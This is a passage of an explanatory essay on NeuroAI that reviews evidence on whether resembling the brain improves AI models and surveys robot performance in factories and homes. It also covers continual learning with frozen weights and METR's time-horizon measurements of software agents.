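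Whether alignment falls or only levels off may depend on the training data. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly used datasets of one to two million images, while many of the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested were trained on far larger ones taken from the internet.

Raugel and colleagues provide the main evidence that bigger networks still become more brain-like. Among four sizes of one vision transformer, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, the average correlation with the scans rose steadily from 0.096 to 0.107, a small gain for a fiftyfold increase in size. Most of the gain came from higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex, which the monkey studies did not cover. A larger network could therefore match the human cortex as a whole slightly better while matching IT worse.

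Alignment also rises if engineers train for it. In 2023 Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those ClickMe players had highlighted. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any others, without losing accuracy, and the 2022 paper that introduced the method reported improved accuracy. That is some evidence that human-like vision helps, but the highlights also mark where the object is, and such detailed labels could help a network whether or not they made it more like a brain.

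### Grid cells

Researchers can also build in a resemblance without meaning to, and the best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells. Each of these cells, found in a region next to the hippocampus, fires when a rat reaches any of several points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, trained networks to track their position from their speed and direction, and found units with grid-like patterns. Since evolution and training had both produced grids, this could suggest that they are the natural solution to navigation, unless the researchers' design choices had built in the pattern.

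In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 such networks with different settings. Nearly 90% learned to track their position, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. The outcome depended heavily on the training signal researchers chose. The networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire in one location. Grids emerged when each simulated cell was excited at its preferred location and suppressed in a ring around it, a pattern that real place cells are not known to have.

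Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids and which would not. That answers the charge that the grids were a fluke, but it also confirms that the grids depend on those settings as well as on the task. For engineers, it matters more that most of the networks navigated without grids, so this resemblance to the brain was not necessary for navigation.

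### Making language models less like the brain

The strongest causal evidence comes from deliberately changing how closely a model aligns with the brain. Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. They used fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, an American storytelling programme.

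To make a "brain-misaligned" model, Merlin and Toneva attached a small component that learned to predict the brain scans from the model's activity. Its corrections would normally flow back into the model and make the scans easier to predict, but the researchers reversed the sign of these corrections so that the model changed to make prediction harder. The model also kept training on the text that the participants had read, to preserve its ordinary language ability. A "brain-preserving" model went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real link between scans and text to unlearn. For a "brain-tuned" model, the researchers kept the normal sign, which increased alignment.

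They tested the models on more than 200 datasets about grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and how sentences fit together. In each test, a small classifier predicts the answer, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's internal activity. A version won a test only if its lead was statistically significant. The table shows whether the overall difference in wins was also significant. Here p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally good.

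| Model and text | Preserving beat misaligned | Tuned beat preserving | Tuned beat the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | No significant overall gain |
| BERT, *Moth* | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | p = 0.055 | p < 0.001 | No significant overall gain |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | Inconsistent | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
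| Llama, *Moth* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |

The results are fairly uniform in direction, except in the case where the training clearly removed alignment for only three participants. Their size is less clear, because a win rate counts how often one version beat another, so a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 20.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment is necessary for good linguistic competence, but there is a more modest explanation. The brain areas they used respond to words, grammar and meaning, so a model can stop predicting those areas only by losing or scrambling information about them. Tests for that information will then find less of it. The experiment shows that the brain and the tests depend on overlapping information, which would be true even if studying the brain couldn't help improve language models. Shuffling the scans controls for the training procedure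 but not for the loss of information. A stricter control would make a model bad at predicting something else that depends on language, such as the activity of another language model, and compare the damage.

Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs in which the misaligned and preserving models predicted text about equally well. In these pairs, losing alignment therefore did no measurable harm to text prediction, the skill that LLMs learn in pre-training.

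The brain-tuned models are more interesting to engineers. The fairest comparison for them is with the original model, because the preserving model's odd training may have made it worse. Tuning on the *Moth* scans brought a significant overall gain for all three models, but tuning on the *Harry Potter* scans did so only for Llama. There were over three times as many *Moth* scans per person, so more brain data may help. But the *Moth* stories also gave the models more text to train on, and the original model was not trained on any of it.

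### Training on brain data

In 2025 Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva also tuned three families of speech models, using brain scans of people listening to stories. The tuned models did better on a range of tests, particularly tests of meaning. Toneva reports that such models also predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and that their layers match the order of processing in the brain more closely. Speech models learn from raw sound and can pick up a lot about pronunciation but little about meaning, so the scans may have supplied some of the missing information, though written transcripts might have done the same for much less money.

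In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes extending this approach to large general-purpose models. Donoso argues that everything people write or say comes from their brains, so text is only a partial record of the thinking behind it. Brain scans might capture some of the rest, such as how strongly a person valued an option before choosing it. Because scans are scarce, Donoso would save them for the training steps where they could matter most. Donoso proposes two methods: reinforcement learning from human brain, a counterpart to training on people's ratings, and chain of thought from human brain, which would supplement the written examples of reasoning that developers use.

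The proposal is theoretical, and collecting enough data would be a serious obstacle. The *Harry Potter* participants read two words a second, so an hour of scanning gives 7,200 words of text matched to brain scans. Collecting a billion words would take about 139,000 hours, and a billion words is less than a ten-thousandth of the text DeepSeek-V3 learned from. Developers could make the amount more manageable by using scans only at important steps, as they already do with human ratings.

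The argument that models need brain data is weaker than it was in January. Donoso attributes models' limited reasoning and planning partly to learning from the surface of human behaviour, but models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics without any brain data. Such data may be more useful for learning human values, because people's ratings are an imperfect record of what they care about and no proof checker can correct them. Even there, someone would have to show that a scan is more informative than asking the person a few more questions.

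### Prediction and explanation

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they can learn from models that predict the brain well. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large models trained on brain data, in the hope that these models will keep improving with scale, as LLMs did. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether such models will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Brunton has argued elsewhere that the future of NeuroAI lies in systems with bodies.

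TRIBE v2, for example, predicts people's fMRI responses to films, sound and text. It passes the film or text through existing AI models and maps those models' activity to the brain, according to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). Researchers could use it to test an experiment on a computer before paying for a scanner. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) welcomes this use but points out that such a model doesn't explain how receptors, wiring or the balance between excitation and inhibition produce the activity it predicts. The same paper raises a similar problem with a model of the mouse visual cortex, even though that model predicts the activity of individual neurons and can adapt to a new mouse with little extra training.

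Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that large models predict brain activity well but think the main challenge is to link a model's computations to the mechanisms behind that activity. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts such models with Newton's laws, which can be used to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A model with a huge number of parameters may have no such short explanation.

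Toneva suggests getting around the problem by treating these models like laboratory animals. Nobody designed a fruit fly to test a theory, but biologists learn from it by changing one thing and seeing what happens. The word-length experiment worked this way. It explained a puzzling result, although it revealed a coincidence rather than a principle of the brain.

The dispute matters to engineers because they can't borrow a principle that nobody has been able to state. They could instead train a new model to match TRIBE v2's predictions, which cost much less than brain scans. But those predictions are based on the activity of existing AI models, so the new model would mostly copy those models, plus whatever the scans had added.

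### Cause or by-product

The evidence best fits the view that resemblance to the brain is mostly a by-product of learning about the same world. In the seven-billion-parameter network that Raugel and colleagues studied, the average correlation with the brain reached half its final value after only about 2% of training. The network came to match early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex much later. Any system that learns from photographs has to learn edges, textures and common objects, as a brain does. After that, there are many ways to improve, and nothing in particular steers a network toward the brain's way. This would explain why accuracy and alignment rose together for years and then diverged.

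This also makes alignment with the brain a poor guide for choosing a design. An engineer who had chosen vision networks by how well they predicted activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT) would have rejected many of the most accurate ones, which counts against Gershman's argument that convergence with the brain is a sign that engineers are on the right track.

The case that resembling the brain improves a model's performance depends mainly on the tuning experiments. These suggest that brain recordings can give small models some useful information, but none shows that the benefit comes from resembling the brain. Researchers could test this by tuning two copies of a larger model on the same stories, one to match people's scans and the other to match the activity of a different AI model. If the copy tuned on scans did better on skills that neither had practised, that would be good evidence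 that resembling the brain improves ability.

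## Where systems in use still fall short of people

Researchers have so far tuned only fairly small models on brain recordings, so much of the case for NeuroAI rests on what the best systems in use still do badly. Zador and colleagues make this case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025. They name three gaps between AI and animals: AI struggles to act in the physical world, it mostly stops learning once its developers release it, and it uses too much energy and data. They think scaling alone is unlikely to close these gaps because they come from the way engineers design AI systems.

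The third gap is mostly about cost. The first two concern what AI can do at all, and can be checked against the robots and software agents of late 2026.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers easily do things people find hard, such as chess and calculus, but struggle with things people do without effort, such as walking or recognising a face. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He thought people don't notice how much work seeing and moving involve because animals had refined these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. Programmers can write down the rules of calculus because they were taught them, but they can't write down how they catch a ball.

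Now that engineers train networks instead of writing rules, a lack of data and practice may also explain why robots lag behind people at physical tasks. The internet holds trillions of words, and a computer can check a proof or a program automatically, but there is no comparable record of the forces in people's fingers as they fold towels. A language model can also attempt a proof a thousand times without damaging anything, whereas a robot learning to handle glasses may break them.

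More data should help today's robots a great deal if they mainly lack data, but only up to a point if evolution gave animals special machinery for movement.

### Robots in factories and homes

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) surveys what robots could do without human control in February 2026. Robots did well where the surroundings were controlled or small errors didn't matter. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, and wheeled robots and drones already deliver food in several cities. Handling objects takes more precision, since a hand that far off would miss a glass. Most robots that handle objects were therefore still in laboratories, apart from those doing simple jobs such as picking items in warehouses. They were typically three to ten times slower than people, though a robot can make up for some of that by working 20 hours a day.

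Several companies put humanoid robots into factories in 2026. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials in garment factories, where robots separate pieces of soft fabric for sewing. In a separate trial at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, about one every 12.6 seconds. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that Xiaomi needed four months of adjustments to reach a 98% success rate on some tasks in its car factory.

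In September, the Californian company Figure ran the most informative household trial. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots running Figure's Helix 2.5 model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered before.

| Task | Conditions | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items | Warehouses arranged around the robot | Over 99% | Rivière and Denain |
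| Folding napkins | One kind of item, 24 hours without a break | 99.4% | Rivière and Denain |
| Separating fabric | One product and one type of fabric | 97% | Xinhua |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Company's own tests | 95% | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | Company's own tests | 75% | Rivière and Denain |
| Three household chores | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Salvador |

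These figures come from different companies with different rules, but success clearly drops as the surroundings and objects become less predictable. High success rates on single steps can also be misleading, because a robot that completes each step of a ten-step job 97% of the time finishes the whole job only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). This helps explain why the general manager of the company behind the fabric robots told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes well but can't yet run an entire production flow without people.

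Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials of three household chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). They had practised all three chores, but in other places and with other towels, toys and bedding. The rules were strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

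A 56% success rate is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar house but far below what a person would manage. If each of the three chores succeeded independently at that rate, a robot asked to do all of them would finish in about 18% of visits. Figure's rival 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, and owners will be able to schedule a human expert to supervise it remotely on unfamiliar jobs.

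### What made the robots better

Figure also trained a control model with the same architecture, settings and data on the three chores, but without first training it on Index, Figure's huge collection of data on how people behave. The control succeeded in only 9% of trials, so the extra data raised the success rate by 47 points without any change to the design.

爱范儿 reports that no single test task made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, so the gain didn't come mainly from training on the test tasks. Success also rose predictably as Figure added data. Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or 50,400 hours a day. That is more than three times the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimated a four-year-old has spent awake.

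Another company, Physical Intelligence, removed one kind of training data at a time from its 2025 model π0.5 and measured how often the model followed instructions in unfamiliar settings. The rate was 94% for the full model, 80% without web data such as captioned pictures, 67% without data from other types of robot, and 33% without data from robots in many different places. Physical Intelligence later found that its models began to treat recordings of people and recordings of robots alike, and attributed this entirely to more, and more varied, robot data. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* announced that a model that had folded towels could now load dishes, and credited "no new algorithms, no special-case engineering, just new data".

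Zador and colleagues propose two principles from neuroscience for physical action. One is co-design, in which engineers would develop a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did with animals. A human fingertip, for example, has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and the nervous system has circuits to use them. Figure has moved a little in this direction. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that reads touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, both new on the company's latest robot. The robot's human shape probably also makes recordings of people easier to learn from, although that is not why body and controller match in animals.

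The other principle is prediction through interaction. A child spends months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", and can compare how each lift felt with what she expected. Zador and colleagues want robots to learn similarly, by predicting the results of their actions and correcting the errors. They accept that researchers still dispute the evidence for predictive coding, the theory that the whole cortex works by passing on prediction errors.

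Figure's largest gain came instead from recordings of other bodies doing things. Interaction did matter for movement, since Figure trained the part of Helix 02 that controls balance in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varying the physics so the skill would carry over to real robots. So far, trial and error seems to help a robot stay upright, while recordings of people seem to help it work out what to do with objects such as a duvet.

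Layered control is the idea these robots most plausibly share with the brain. When the head turns, a reflex steadies the eyes in about 10 milliseconds, too fast to involve the cortex. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days, then passes the new setting to the fast circuit. Helix 02 likewise has a fast balance controller beneath slower layers that interpret the scene and choose movements.

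The layered design may be inspired by the brain or may simply be necessary, because a falling robot can't wait for a large network to compute a response. Roboticists have also built layered controllers since the 1980s. Zador and colleagues want the lower layers to come with mathematical guarantees of safety, which a network trained in simulation doesn't provide. Figure's control experiment kept the architecture fixed, so we can't tell from it how much the layers contributed.

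### Why released models stop learning

Zador and colleagues contrast a doctor, who learns from every patient, with a program that reads medical images. The program does worse at a second hospital that uses different scanners, and it can't correct itself. Most released models, including LLMs, have frozen weights, so using them does not change them.

Developers have good reasons to keep a model fixed after training. Training on new material can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which brains avoid with separate fast and slow memory systems. Storing a separate model for each user would also be difficult. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so copies for a billion users would need 671 million terabytes. Safety tests done on a fixed model may also no longer hold if the model changes with every conversation. Zador and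 colleagues acknowledge that systems that keep learning will be harder to certify and regulate.

Engineers have several ways to work around frozen weights. The simplest is to put new information into the model's context, the text it processes when it answers. An insurance office that wants an AI assistant to learn how it handles claims could include its rules and past conversations. Contexts have grown from thousands of tokens to millions. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 96,000 tokens, so a million tokens would hold about ten working days of talk, far less experience than an employee of five years can draw on.

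The office could also use retrieval, in which software searches its files and adds the most relevant passages to the context. Or it could let the assistant keep a memory file, where the assistant writes notes such as "flood claims need two photographs" and reads them at the start of the next session. Both work well for facts that can be put into words. They are less suited to skills such as sensing that a claim looks suspicious, and information is lost if the assistant doesn't write it down or doesn't find the note later.

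Fine-tuning does change the weights, by training the model further on the office's own examples. It need not mean storing a whole new model. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + AB

If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, fine-tuning can store its correction to W as the product of two smaller tables, A (4,096 by 16) and B (16 by 4,096). Together, A and B have 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. But developers usually fine-tune in occasional batches, away from the live system, and fine-tuning can still make a model worse at other things.

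Zador and colleagues say these workarounds "simulate memory without implementing learning". They want models with several memory systems that change at different speeds, and signals that act like dopamine and other neuromodulators to control when each system learns. Fellous and colleagues write in the original workshop report that language models have only two timescales, a long pre-training phase and fast use that leaves the weights unchanged.

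Models change somewhat faster than this suggests, because developers keep replacing them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a better version in November. Replacement also spreads lessons in a way people can't match. When one self-driving car meets a strange junction, the company can train on the recording and update the whole fleet. But the car doesn't learn from the encounter itself, and an assistant doesn't learn from a user's correction unless the developer later trains on that conversation.

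### How far agents get with frozen weights

METR's time horizons measure how much software agents can do despite these limits. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and, for illustration, k = 0.85, a model would succeed on about 81% of five-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 100-hour tasks.

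In METR's November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. It now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Frozen weights therefore don't prevent models from doing more than three working days of software work, at least when the answer can be checked.

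The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact length of any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

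Agents do worse in ordinary work too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style forecasts of agents' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts start from a general index of capability, so the comparison isn't a direct test of METR's results. Real projects depend on knowledge that staff build up over months, while METR's testers come to each task without it, as a new contractor would. The learning gap could therefore explain some of the shortfall, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of unclear instructions or answers that are hard to check.

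Judgment is another weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when nobody can define success or the outcome takes a long time to arrive, as with choosing a research direction. However, METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

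Reinforcement learning was partly inspired by experiments on animal conditioning, and this is the main contribution of brain and behaviour research to the latest gains in agents. But that contribution is decades old. What changed recently is that tasks with automatic checks, and the computation to train on them, became more plentiful.

### Whether the gaps are architectural

If the gap in physical ability comes from the robots' architecture, robots of the present design should stop improving at some point as they get more data. Figure's trial is the closest thing to a test, and it showed no sign of that point between 9% and 56%. Zador and colleagues wrote in their April 2026 abstract of AI's "inability to interact with the physical world", but by October they had softened this to a "limited ability to interact robustly".

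Their claim could still turn out to be right, because reliability gets harder to improve as it rises. Index roughly halved Figure's failure rate, from 91% to 44%. Reaching the 1% that warehouses expect would take between five and six more halvings. If each one needed ten times as much data, Figure would need about 300,000 times as much, and a design that needed less would be very valuable. Figure might need far less, and its later trials should show how quickly the failure rate falls.

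The learning gap is more likely to come from the architecture. A transformer has no built-in way to decide which parts of a day's work should permanently change its weights. According to the workshop report, attempts to add continual learning to language models have damaged what the models learned in their initial training. Results from the Google group's models that change some weights while reading suggest that engineers can reduce the problem, but those models are small. It is also unclear how much a model needs to learn permanently if its notes and context keep improving and better models keep replacing it.

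Even a lasting gap would not show that AI needs the brain's solution unless nothing else would work, and warehouses already offer a counterexample. Amazon's Vulcan handles items from books to bags of sweets, but it is a fixed arm in an area without people, and Amazon achieved this partly by making the job easier. The workshop report similarly proposes that a body is necessary for general intelligence because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. The same reasoning would imply that living cells are necessary, since every agreed example is also made of them.

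Researchers could test the brain's solutions the way Figure tested its data. For robots, they could train two copies of a model on the same recordings and give only one fast reflexes driven by touch. For learning, they could put two copies of an agent in the same office for six months. Both would keep memory files, but only one would train each night on the most important events. If the copy that trained did better at work that depends on experience, without getting worse at anything else, that would be good evidence for learning on several timescales.
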